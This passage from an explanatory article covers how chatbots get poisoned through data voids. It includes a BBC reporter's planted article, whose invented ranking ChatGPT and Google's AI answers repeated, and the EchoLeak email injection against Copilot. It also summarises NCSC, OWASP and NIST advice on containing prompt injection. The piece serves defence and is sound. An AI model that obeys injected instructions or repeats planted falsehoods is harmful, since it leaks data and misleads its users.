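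NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard emphasises the network's enormous output, while Alyukov et al. blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, so a search returns whatever exists. The poisoning experiments support the data-void explanation for chatbots that search the web, because a document's rank mattered more in those experiments than its share of the corpus.

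The two explanations lead to different kinds of curation. An operator who blames the network's output would block its sites, which works until new ones appear, while one who blames data voids would add reliable pages on neglected subjects, as Zscaler did in the DeBank test.

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single article can fill a data void. The article, published on a personal website, ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs and put Germain first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the invented ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so no other pages competed with the false one.

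### What operators are told to do

Official guidance now treats prompt injection as a risk that operators have to contain because they can't expect to eliminate it. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing it too closely with SQL injection, an analogy NIST has used. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, but the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

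The NCSC therefore advises operators to limit the damage with ordinary software. When a model reads text from an outsider, the system should reduce the model's privileges to those the outsider would have. The stranger who sent the EchoLeak email had no right to read the company's files, so under this rule Copilot couldn't have opened them while the email was in its context. The rule also has the drawback that Reddy and Gujral acknowledge, since some legitimate questions require both outside email and company files.

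OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications. It recommends labelling outside content, giving the model only the access it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and testing the system with simulated attacks. In a separate entry on retrieval, it advises operators to enforce access rights within the index, accept documents only from verified sources, check the corpus for hidden text and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. With such logs, New York's staff could have checked whether the chatbot had retrieved the city's law on cash before it told shops they could refuse cash payments.

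NIST advises designers to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. Designers can divide the work among models with different permissions, or let a model access untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. CaMeL, which separates the planner from the reader, is one such design.
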